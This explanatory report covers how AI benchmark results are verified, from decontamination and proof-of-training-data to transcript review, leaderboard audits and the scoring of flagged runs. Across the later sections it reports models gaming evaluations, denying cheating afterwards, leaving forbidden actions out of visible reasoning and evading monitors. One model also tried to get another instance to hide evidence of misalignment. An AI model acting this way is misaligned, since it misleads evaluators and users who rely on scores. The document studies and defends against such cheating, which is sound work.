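The reliability of a developer's claim to have removed test questions from its training data depends on the method it used. Anthropic explains its method in the system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. It removed documents containing at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer test items, it compared sequences of 20 consecutive tokens and removed documents that overlapped by more than 40% with any evaluation. It also removed documents containing certain canary strings. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for fragments of the benchmarks and found low contamination for many of the benchmarks.

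This description is detailed enough to show what the filters would miss. A forum post that quotes one question and its answer passes the five-pair rule. A lightly edited copy of a test item can pass the overlap rule, because the rule looks for exact token sequences. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 40% is a share of the training document or of the test item. If it is the document, a long web page could include an entire question and stay well below the limit.

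Anthropic found that some test material had survived in the training data. The evidence came from an AIME question about the divisors of 2025, which asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability in lowest terms. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly counted 27,904 suitable subsets out of 32,768, but then subtracted one by mistake. Its fraction, 27,903/32,768, should have led to the answer 60,671. Instead, the model wrote 237, which is correct because 27,904/32,768 simplifies to 109/128. When Anthropic investigated, it found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training data.

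Few developers publish a failure of their own filters in such detail, and the disclosure is credible partly because Anthropic had little to gain from it. But it is still incomplete. The Opus 4.6 card refers readers to the earlier card for the method, adds that decontamination is "not an exact science", and gives no overlap figures for individual benchmarks. It reports a score of 99.79% on AIME 2025 and warns that contamination may have inflated it, but doesn't estimate by how much.

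To confirm a removal claim, an auditor would need the final, filtered training data and permission to search it with methods the developer had not used, because the developer's filter log shows only what the filter caught.

### "We did not train on this benchmark"

A developer's statement that it did not train a model on a benchmark can mean that it did not deliberately add the benchmark's files, that no copy of the questions was in the training data, or that it did not train the model on similar tasks. One of these claims can be true when the others are false.

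Anthropic's account of ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzle benchmarks, shows why the wording of these statements matters. Anthropic says that it trained Opus 4.6 on the public dataset for ARC-AGI-1 but did no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the model on private puzzles and measured scores of 94% on ARC-AGI-1 and 69% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's disclosure means that the model had practised on puzzles of the same kind as the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, not that it had seen the test puzzles themselves. That practice matters to anyone who uses the score to measure how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. The statement about ARC-AGI-2 doesn't rule out incidental exposure, because that benchmark's public puzzles went online in March 2025, before the model's training cut-off.

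A developer's claim that its training data contained no copy of a test could be refuted if the model recites a long passage of the test verbatim or if a well-designed exposure test gives a positive result. Neither would refute a claim that the developer didn't train on the test deliberately, since the questions could have been included by accident. To check intent, an investigator would need internal records, such as those showing which datasets the developer chose for each stage of training and why.

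### What developers have to publish

Public disclosure rules mostly concern copyright, privacy and general transparency, and require too little detail to settle a dispute about whether a model was trained on test questions. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026. A third, voluntary scheme, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose.

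| Scheme | What it asks about training data | Does it ask about overlap with tests? |
|---|---|---|
| EU template | Names of large public datasets, the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, and general descriptions of other sources | No |
| California AB 2013 | A high-level summary, including sources or owners, approximate number of data points, collection periods and cleaning | No |
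| Transparency Index | The five largest sources of each kind, size, languages, processing, and whether a third party has direct access | Yes |

An outsider might want to know whether a model was trained on the AIME 2025 questions. If an EU summary listed a mathematics forum among the scraped domains, that would show that the model could have been trained on questions posted there. It would not show which pages the developer collected or whether a filter later removed them. If the developer scraped 100,000 domains, the summary would list 10,000, and a copy of the questions could be on any of the other 90,000. A Californian summary has to give the period of data collection, which could help to check a cut-off date, but a general description of cleaning would not show whether the cleaning worked.

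The Transparency Index rates whether developers measure and disclose the overlap between their training data and the data they use to test capabilities. Wan and colleagues found that no company did so adequately, not even IBM, whose overall score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. Even a full score would only show that a company had published a figure, because the index rates disclosure and does not audit the underlying data.

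The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google was significantly late with its documentation for Gemini 2.5.

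These disclosures are most useful for catching contradictions. If a developer denies using a dataset that its own summary lists, an outsider can prove the denial false. A developer can't use the disclosures to defend its score, because they can't show that a test question was absent from the training data.

### Assertions to an evaluator

A developer may tell an outside evaluator things it won't publish. METR, which tests whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm, now asks developers to confirm specific statements its conclusions depend on. It used an "assurance checklist" when it tested GPT-5 in 2025, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading.

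When METR evaluated a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it published a summary of OpenAI's assertions, matched to the assumptions they support. One assumption was that training had given the model no incentive to hide relevant information. To support this, OpenAI asserted that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Another assumption was that METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence. Here, OpenAI asserted that it knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results and had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.

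Specific statements from a developer are more useful than a general assurance because a reader can see which conclusion would fail if one of them were false. The developer also has to put a precise question to its own staff, and a false answer is harder to explain away if an employee or a leaked document contradicts it. The evaluator can sometimes test part of a statement. METR tried OpenAI's own Codex software with the model, in case it drew out abilities that METR's software had missed, but the model seemed to perform worse with it. This result is consistent with OpenAI not having withheld a better method, but doesn't prove that.

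METR states that it did not independently verify OpenAI's assertions and assumed they were true. Even if they are true, "no direct training pressure" does not exclude indirect pressure, and the strength of "no known evidence" depends on whom OpenAI asked and how thorough the search was.

None of the published assertions is about test questions in the training data, probably because METR wanted an upper limit on what the model could do. Contamination would make the model look more capable and push the assessment towards caution, whereas hidden abilities could make a dangerous model look safe. An evaluator ranking models worries instead about inflated scores, and so needs an assertion about contamination. A useful one would go beyond saying that the data is clean and name the benchmark and its version, the training stages and outside suppliers that the search covered, the search method, and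 the number of matches found.

The terms on which an evaluator gets information affect how far readers can rely on a developer's claims. For its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received updated answers to a questionnaire under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions because of that review. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

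METR got better terms in a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report. They could still redact their own private information, and they could withdraw without any announcement before approving any of that information for publication. Unannounced withdrawals are a particular problem for readers drawing conclusions from the assertions in such a report, because a company that could not give a reassuring answer may not appear in it.

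### Proof-of-learning

Technical methods could replace some of this trust by making a developer demonstrate how it produced a model. Jia and colleagues introduced the earliest such method, proof-of-learning, in 2021 as a way to settle who owns a model. During training, the developer periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. It also records the state of the training algorithm and which data items it used between checkpoints. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training on the listed items, and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint. The two will rarely be identical, because hardware introduces small random differences.

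*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes using this method to check that a developer has trained only on data from a public trust. The method needs to detect when a developer trains first on a private collection and then on the approved data. That developer could present the second stage as the whole training run and claim that the partly trained model was a random starting point.

Researchers have since found ways to forge these records. A forger can choose starting weights close to those of the finished model, or design or reorder the data so that training that looks honest moves towards it. Proof-of-learning also aims to stop only forgers who use less computing power than the original training did. This makes sense for a thief claiming someone else's model, but a developer hiding its training data may be willing to use more.

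### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-data. With high probability, the verifier should accept a true account of the training data and reject a false one, even if the dishonest developer uses as much computing as it feasibly can. The developer gives the verifier its data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier then makes three main checks.

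1. **Data order.** The developer computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every data item, and combines these hashes into a seed. The seed determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one bit of one item produces an unrelated order, so a developer can't swap in a cleaner dataset afterwards and still match the checkpoints.
2. **Memorisation.** A model briefly becomes unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. The verifier measures this as the average loss on unseen items minus the loss on the training item, and looks for a jump at the checkpoint where the developer says the item was used. A sample of 1% of the data is enough.
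3. **Retraining.** The verifier repeats selected segments of the training and compares the results with the reported checkpoints. Suppose the weights moved about 10 units during a segment and the repeat ends 0.2 units from the reported checkpoint. The error is then 2%, and the verifier judges whether hardware noise could explain it.

The memorisation check can also reveal that a developer skipped data it claims to have used. By definition, 10% of unseen items fall in the lowest tenth of jumps for unseen items. If 4% of the claimed training items fall in that range, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the claimed items.

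In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, these checks caught records spliced together from two training runs and records with invented intermediate checkpoints. The memorisation and data-order checks used 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Retraining one of the run's 18 segments would add almost 6%. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce part of the run, which may be hard to obtain for the largest models.

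The method is weakest against small additions, which are the usual form of training contamination. Choi and colleagues detected added data by retraining a segment to which they had added 5% unreported code or 50% unreported web text. They acknowledge that the method would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments. A benchmark is much smaller than the additions they tested. Twelve copies of 1,000 questions averaging 100 tokens each come to 1.2 million tokens, about 0.24% of one GPT-2 segment. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, 12 copies raised the accuracy of a model the size of GPT-2 by almost 15 percentage points. If all the copies were in one of the 18 segments, a verifier who retrained two segments at random would have only an 11% chance of even picking the right one.

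In a contamination dispute, unlike a general audit, the verifier knows which questions to look for. Choi and colleagues explain that the memorisation check misses unreported data because the verifier cannot test items it doesn't know about. But a verifier with the checkpoints and a suspect benchmark could look for a sudden improvement on the benchmark's questions between consecutive checkpoints. This might reveal exposure that the finished model had largely forgotten. Such an improvement would be harder to detect near the end of training, where Choi and colleagues found weaker memorisation.

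The method does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own outputs, because nobody can specify the data in advance. Anthropic and other leading developers use reinforcement learning extensively after the initial training. A successful proof for the initial training would therefore leave later stages unchecked, including any training on tasks that resemble a benchmark.

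Developers would also have to reveal some of their most valuable secrets to the verifier. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster would have no outside connection or permanent storage, and would report only whether the developer had passed. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement but leave its design to future work.

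No frontier developer appears to have announced using either procedure on a model. Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal without a mathematical guarantee, and the largest model in their main experiments had one billion parameters. A developer could adopt part of the scheme now by saving its checkpoints, data order and hashes, which a later auditor would need to run the checks.

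## Finding rule-breaking and leaked answers in the records of test runs

A model that never trained on the test questions can still find the answers during the test, or satisfy the scorer without doing the task. The transcripts usually show how it got its score, but reading them takes a long time. One set of cybersecurity tests at UK AISI produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. Spot checks are quicker but often miss rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 60% chance of seeing no cheating. Evaluators therefore have language models read every transcript, and people check what the models flag.

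### How transcript review works

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, set out a general procedure based on the practices of UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other evaluators. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system built specifically to find cheating. Combining the two gives these steps:

1. Write down what counts as breaking the rules. CAISI gives its reviewer models a list of known risks for each benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. An "other" category covers shortcuts that nobody predicted.
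2. Give the reviewer models the intended solution and the original score. CAISI found that without this information, they struggled to tell whether a run had succeeded, and they flagged unusual but legitimate solutions.
3. Flag generously at first, for example by flagging every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the intended one. People can dismiss a false alarm, but they may never see a run that the reviewers missed.
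4. Combine several reviewers. CAISI uses three models, which each give a confidence from 1 to 10, and it counts an average of 5 or more as a detection. Scores of 9, 6 and 2 would count (the average is 5.7), while 8, 3 and 2 would not (4.3). Disagreements also help staff find rules that need clearer wording.
5. Check the flagged runs by hand. CAISI's reviewers list the relevant message numbers, so a person can go straight to the evidence. Dubois and colleagues warn that reviewer models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.
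6. Store the human labels, so that later versions of the system can be tested on them.
7. Measure what the reviewers missed, using known cases of cheating and a sample of the transcripts they did not flag.

Stored labels are most useful when an evaluator switches to a new reviewer model, because Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole setup after such a change. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) tried three models in a reviewer built to find flawed reasoning in transcripts. One frequently failed to return its verdict in a valid format, and only the last one tried, Claude Opus 4.6, classified transcripts well enough to use.

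A reviewer's accuracy also depends on the behaviour it has to detect. Dubois and colleagues built a reviewer to find runs in which a model refused a hacking task. On 400 labelled samples, its F1 score was 0.998, where 1 means it caught every refusal with no false alarms. Cheating is probably harder to detect, because the forbidden step may be one command among hundreds and the model may not mention it.

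Missed cases are hard to measure when cheating is rare. If a person reads 100 unflagged transcripts and finds no cheating, the rate among all unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Among 6,000 unflagged transcripts, that would be 180 missed cases. Lowering the limit to 0.3% would require reading about 1,000 transcripts. Testing the reviewers on known cases takes less work, but those cases are probably easier to spot than the missed ones because somebody has already noticed them. Sensitivity measured this way is therefore likely to be too high.

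### CAISI's search of its old logs

In December 2025, CAISI published results from running its system on logs from past evaluations. Staff confirmed by hand every case of successful cheating they reported.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (find a secret string by solving a hacking challenge) | 40 | GPT-5 found the answer online three times, and o3 did so once |
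| SWE-bench Verified (fix real software bugs) | 498 | o3 looked up a newer version of the code on two tasks; o4-mini passed the tests on five tasks without a proper fix |
| CVE-Bench (exploit a known software vulnerability) | 15 | Several models, including Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o, caused the required effect without using the vulnerability |

These cases barely affect scores on SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each task once, so o4-mini's five cases are worth one percentage point. CVE-Bench is more vulnerable because each of its 15 tasks is worth almost seven points. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so those tasks were largely at fault.

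Attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models in the Cybench analysis tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts at the tasks, but none ever guessed correctly. All five models in the SWE-bench analysis edited test files, which had no effect because the scorer restores those files before grading. Failed attempts leave the score valid, but they suggest that it depends on the scorer's defences, which may be weaker on another benchmark.

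CAISI warns that its system may have missed cases. CAISI collected the logs for other purposes, and the models and number of runs differed between benchmarks, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking models.

Later work found that successful cheating was far more common. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Models passed only 26.1% of tasks without cheating. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with CAISI's finding of cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, but CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, including failures. Measured the same way, Kouremetis's figure would be about 15%, still about 50 times as high. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, and part from newer models being better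 at finding answers. In CAISI's logs, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable models, successfully used online solutions to Cybench tasks.

### Attempted cheating in UK AISI's tests

In July 2026, UK AISI published a study of attempted cheating by AI models. A monitoring model read the transcripts of five models' cybersecurity runs and labelled both whole runs and individual actions. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The share of runs in which the monitor found attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Common methods included searching the web for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

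These rates do not measure how much cheating raised the scores, because they include failed attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often. UK AISI suggests that training methods have a large effect on how often a model cheats. This is plausible, but five models from two developers are too few to establish it.

The study also tested two ways of finding cheating that need fewer resources. One was to ask the model afterwards whether it had done anything suspicious. Models did not reliably admit to their attempts to cheat, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI acknowledges that some models may have misunderstood the rules.

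The other was to read the model's visible reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides at each step whether to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would miss at least these cases. UK AISI could not do the same analysis for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

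A model's visible reasoning can still be strong evidence when it mentions the shortcut. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* describes a case from CheatBench, the non-profit Center for AI Safety's test of cheating by AI models. After seven failed attempts to design a protein, an Opus model found a file of another agent's calculations. It wrote that it should not look at or copy them, then opened the file a second later. But a lack of such remarks does little to show that a model followed the rules, so reviewers also need the record of its commands and their output.

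### Correcting a rate for detector error

The share of runs that a detector flags differs from the true rate of cheating, because the detector misses some cases and flags some clean runs. If p is the true rate, the flagged rate f is:

f = sensitivity × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

true rate = (f − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

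UK AISI tested its monitor on known cases of cheating to estimate how many it missed, but did not publish the monitor's sensitivity. As an illustration, suppose the monitor flags 80% of runs with real attempts to cheat and 1% of runs without them. It flagged 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 475 runs, or about 60. The estimated share of runs with real attempts is then (12.6 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 14.7%. About 56 of the flagged runs would involve real attempts and four would be false alarms, while the monitor would have missed another 14 attempts.

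| Model | Flagged rate | True rate if sensitivity is 80% | True rate if sensitivity is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 16.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 14.7% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 13.2% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 8.6% | 11.5% |

The monitor may catch a larger share of attempts by some models than by others. Opus 4.7 often writes no reasoning, which could make its attempts harder to spot. If the monitor caught 60% of its attempts and 80% of Sol's, the true rates would be 13.7% and 14.7%, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 3.5 percentage points to 1.

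UK AISI describes its rates as lower bounds, which is correct if the monitor's missed attempts outnumber its false positives. With a false positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%, Sol's true rate would be 10.1%, below the flagged rate. UK AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, but it hasn't published a false positive rate, so readers can't tell how well this worked.

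Estimates of sensitivity are often imprecise too. If a detector catches 16 of 20 known cases, the best estimate of its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With a false positive rate of 1%, Sol's true rate could then be between 12.4% and 21.0%. That range does not account for chance variation in the 475 runs.

The correction fails when cheating is rarer than false positives. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 0.4% of runs, the formula gives a negative cheating rate. Checking every flagged run by hand, as CAISI did for successful cheating, avoids this by removing nearly all the false positives. The true rate is then roughly the confirmed rate divided by the detector's sensitivity. If CAISI's system had a sensitivity of 80%, o4-mini's five confirmed cases would suggest about six in total.

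### Faults that make a model look worse

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. Before its study of cheating, UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine anonymous models, each of which had attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025) reports that about 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of B4's messages were refusals, which it typically entered with the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scorer recorded these runs as failures, but they don't show whether B4 could have solved the tasks.

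The reviewers first noticed B4's refusals when they read a sample of failed runs by hand. They then used transcript length, which is very easy to measure, to find out how common the problem was. They also counted tool calls and searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Having a language model check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement cost about £30. At that price, checking all 6,390 would cost roughly £2,100, probably less because many were shorter. This early system read only the models' commentary, so it would have missed a web search that appeared only in a tool call.

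Faulty tasks can lower scores as well. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their corrected version raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking.

### Audits of public leaderboards

People who submit an entry to a public leaderboard usually run the test themselves, so they could cheat as well as the model. In 2026, an audit found that a top entry on the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard had read the test files in 415 of 429 transcripts. Those files contain the checks that decide whether a solution passes.

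Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* explains how an agent could get those files. One company, QuantFlow, had uploaded each task's test folder as part of the setup for its agent, Pilot. QuantFlow said this was an accident, and Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit. Another developer, OpenBlock, had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program, and later apologised. In several runs, a third agent, ForgeCode, had copied solutions from the internet into its own instruction file. Terminal-Bench left that entry on the leaderboard and changed only the scores of the affected runs.

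Terminal-Bench responded differently because it distinguishes a submitter's actions from a model's. It uses "cheating" only for submitters who alter the benchmark or give their agent information about specific tasks. When a model exploits a loophole on its own, Terminal-Bench calls this "reward hacking". CAISI and UK AISI would call both cheating, so one organisation's count of cheating may leave out cases that another would include.

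Submitters to Terminal-Bench must now provide a transcript of every passing run. A reviewer model checks them all, and submitters can challenge its findings. The review should catch many agents that look up answers, but it won't catch faults that make a capable model's runs fail, like B4's refusals. It could also miss solutions hidden in an agent's software, because the transcript might show only a correct answer typed in quickly. A reviewer would have to inspect the agent itself to rule that out.

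Public transcripts also let others check old results when a new loophole is discovered. On SWE-bench, some models could read the project's later history, which included the official fix. CAISI notes that the published logs allowed community members to assess the effect on the leaderboard. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed a score of 81.4%. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project history, which accounts for about 20 points of that score.

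Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should be trusted without an audit trail. The trail would include the results of audits, checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. A benchmark with private questions can't publish all of this without exposing the questions, but CAISI suggests evaluators could release transcripts for a representative sample of tasks.

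### Flaws in the benchmarks themselves

Transcript review finds a loophole only after a model has used it. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for loopholes in advance by building an agent that tried to get high scores without solving any tasks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the agent scored 100% on five of eight well-known benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use.

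Wang and colleagues, from the same team, then automated the search and applied it to ten benchmarks. They found 219 flaws and sorted them into eight types.

| Type of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment |
| Answers included with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs material that the agent supplied |
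| Grading model open to manipulation | Text in the agent's answer can influence the model that grades it |
| Weak text matching | The scorer accepts answers that only resemble a correct one |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the intended task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer relies on results that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require |

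Answers included with the test lead to run-time contamination, while most other flaws allow grader gaming. Wang and colleagues also tried to repair four benchmarks whose basic design was sound. They alternated between attacking the benchmarks and fixing them, which reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two of the four, OSWorld and the web-browsing test WebArena, had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds, by the researchers' measure.

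These audits prove that someone who set out to cheat could get a near-perfect score, but not that the models on the leaderboards did so. On SWE-bench Verified, where the Berkeley method could make almost every task pass, CAISI confirmed only seven cases of successful cheating across five models. To find out whether a particular score is inflated, an evaluator still has to read the transcripts, but the list of flaws helps them decide what to look for.

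### How the rules determine what counts as cheating

Reviewers can't judge an action without knowing what the task allowed. CAISI examined its own prompts and found that some rules were missing and others were too broad. The Cybench prompt, for example, had no rule against looking up solutions online. CAISI also rewrote the rules for CVE-Bench, which changed the status of two actions.

| Action on CVE-Bench | Old prompt | New prompt |
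|---|---|---|
| Downloading the target software's source code | Forbidden, because models could use only the material provided | Allowed |
| Looking up details of the vulnerability online | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Causing the required effect without using the vulnerability | Not mentioned | Counts as a failure |

CAISI allowed the download because human security researchers routinely inspect source code. Under the old rule, a model that obeyed would have been at a disadvantage against one that didn't, so the difference in their scores would have partly measured obedience. The models reviewing transcripts also raised fewer false alarms with the new prompts, which made the rules clearer.

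Internet access creates a similar problem. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that models could install software packages, while other evaluators ran it offline. It learned this from the other evaluators' transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't specify a preferred setting. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. In cybersecurity tests, it lets models install packages and visit approved websites, since people doing this work also consult documentation and reference tools. Reading a manual on an approved site is therefore allowed in the cybersecurity tests but would break the rules of the coding tests.

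Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis compared an ordinary prompt with stricter ones, the strictest of which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under a stricter prompt. Some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure, and blocking internet access would not have stopped that part.

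Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives a rate of 4.1% for the same model in 25 scenarios run by the company Gray Swan. CheatBench puts a file containing the answer where the model can open it and, according to 24tv.ua, does not explicitly forbid using it. Some people would consider it sensible to use a colleague's finished calculations if they found them at work. A model that opens the file may be willing to break rules, or it may have assumed that anything not forbidden was allowed. Repeating the test with an explicit ban would help to separate these explanations. METR also believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model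 cheats, so a published cheating rate should include the instructions the model received.

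## What to do with runs that have been flagged

Once reviewers have confirmed that a model cheated in some of its runs, the evaluator has to decide whether to fail, discard, accept or re-run them. This choice can change the score a great deal. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate of the length of task the model could complete ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending only on how METR treated the flagged runs.

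### What each treatment assumes

An evaluator usually wants to know the honest success rate, the share of runs that the model would have passed with no shortcut available. Suppose a model makes 100 runs. Fifty are clean successes, 30 are clean failures, and 20 passed the scorer but involved cheating. If q is the share of those 20 that the model would have passed honestly, then:

honest success rate = (50 + 20q) / 100

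Nobody has observed q, so each treatment supplies a value for it.

| Treatment | Score | When it equals the honest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score as failure | 50/100 = 50% | The model would have failed all 20 without cheating (q = 0) |
| Discard | 50/80 = 62.5% | It would have passed the 20 as often as it passed the other 80 (q = 62.5%) |
| Count as success | 70/100 = 70% | It would have passed all 20 anyway (q = 1) |
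| Re-run with the leak closed | Usually between 50% and 70% | The new runs show what would have happened without the leak |

Since q must lie between 0 and 1, the honest rate must lie between 50% and 70%. The gap between these bounds is the share of runs that were flagged, here 20 percentage points. The bounds hold whatever the model's reasons for cheating. If a reviewer wrongly flagged an honest success, the true rate is higher but still within the range.

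If the evaluator instead wants to know how often the model completes the task within the rules when a shortcut is available, scoring the flagged runs as failures needs no assumption about q. In the example, this rate is exactly 50%. A company choosing a coding agent may care more about it than about the honest success rate, because a faked bug fix is useless to the company even if the model could have written a real one.

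### When discarding misleads

Discarding looks neutral, but it shifts the score unless q equals the success rate on the other runs. The error is:

error = share flagged × (success rate on unflagged runs − q)

If the model would have passed 30% of the flagged runs honestly, its honest success rate is 56%, and discarding those runs overstates it by 0.2 × (62.5 − 30), or 6.5 percentage points. If it would have passed 90% of them, the honest rate is 68%, and discarding them understates it by 5.5 points.

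Discarding flagged runs seems more likely to overstate than understate a model's ability when the model takes shortcuts because its honest attempts have failed. In an extreme case, a model solves 50 tasks and cheats on the 50 that it can't solve. Discarding the flagged runs gives it a score of 100%, while counting them as failures gives the correct 50%. A leaderboard that discarded flagged runs would therefore reward developers whose models cheat whenever a task gets hard. Discarding runs understates ability when the loopholes are in easy tasks, where the model takes the shortcut only because it is quicker.

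### How the bounds can fail

The lower bound of 50% assumes that all 50 apparently clean successes were clean. If the detector catches 80% of successful cheating, the 20 cases it found imply about 25 in total, with five still among the "clean" successes. If the model would have failed those five tasks without cheating, its true rate could be as low as 45%. If the detector catches only 60%, about 13 cases would be hidden and the rate could be as low as 37%. Undetected cheating doesn't affect the upper bound in the same way, because the score already counts those runs as successes.

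Anthropic has made small corrections to its own published scores after finding cheating that an earlier check had missed. After it released Claude Opus 4.6, it ran an improved detector and found three more cases of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions. The model's score with tools fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. The detector later found further cases on a web search benchmark, for both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

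Fewer flagged runs don't necessarily make the lower bound safer. METR warns that if future models show far less misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. It has some reason for concern, since incidents that OpenAI reported to it included a model trying to instruct another instance to hide evidence of misalignment.

The upper bound can also be wrong, because a failed attempt to cheat may use up the time that the model needed for honest work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports four tasks in which the search for an answer key completely replaced the search for the answer, and the model never gave a usable reply. A scorer records these as ordinary failures. If five of the 30 failures in the example were of this kind and the model would otherwise have passed those tasks, its honest success rate could be as high as 75%.

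### What a re-run measures

If eight of the 20 flagged runs pass with the leak closed, the estimate becomes 58%. With so few re-runs, the 95% confidence interval for q is still wide, at about 19% to 64%. This puts the overall rate between about 54% and 63%, a range less than half as wide as the original.

The new runs have to close the leak without making the task harder in some other way, as cutting off the internet can do.

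Re-running only the flagged attempts can also inflate the score, by giving the model a second chance exactly when its first attempt went badly. Suppose a model can solve a certain task honestly half the time, and cheats whenever it gets stuck. In 100 attempts, it solves the task 50 times and cheats 50 times. If the evaluator re-runs those 50 and the model solves 25 of them, its score is 75%, even though its honest success rate is 50%. Repeating every attempt at the affected tasks, including the clean ones, takes more runs but would give about 50% here.

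### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert needs to complete the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the model attempts each task six times, for roughly 1,000 runs in all. Several people review the flagged runs and decide on any changes to their scores. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and the time horizon is where the curve crosses 50%.

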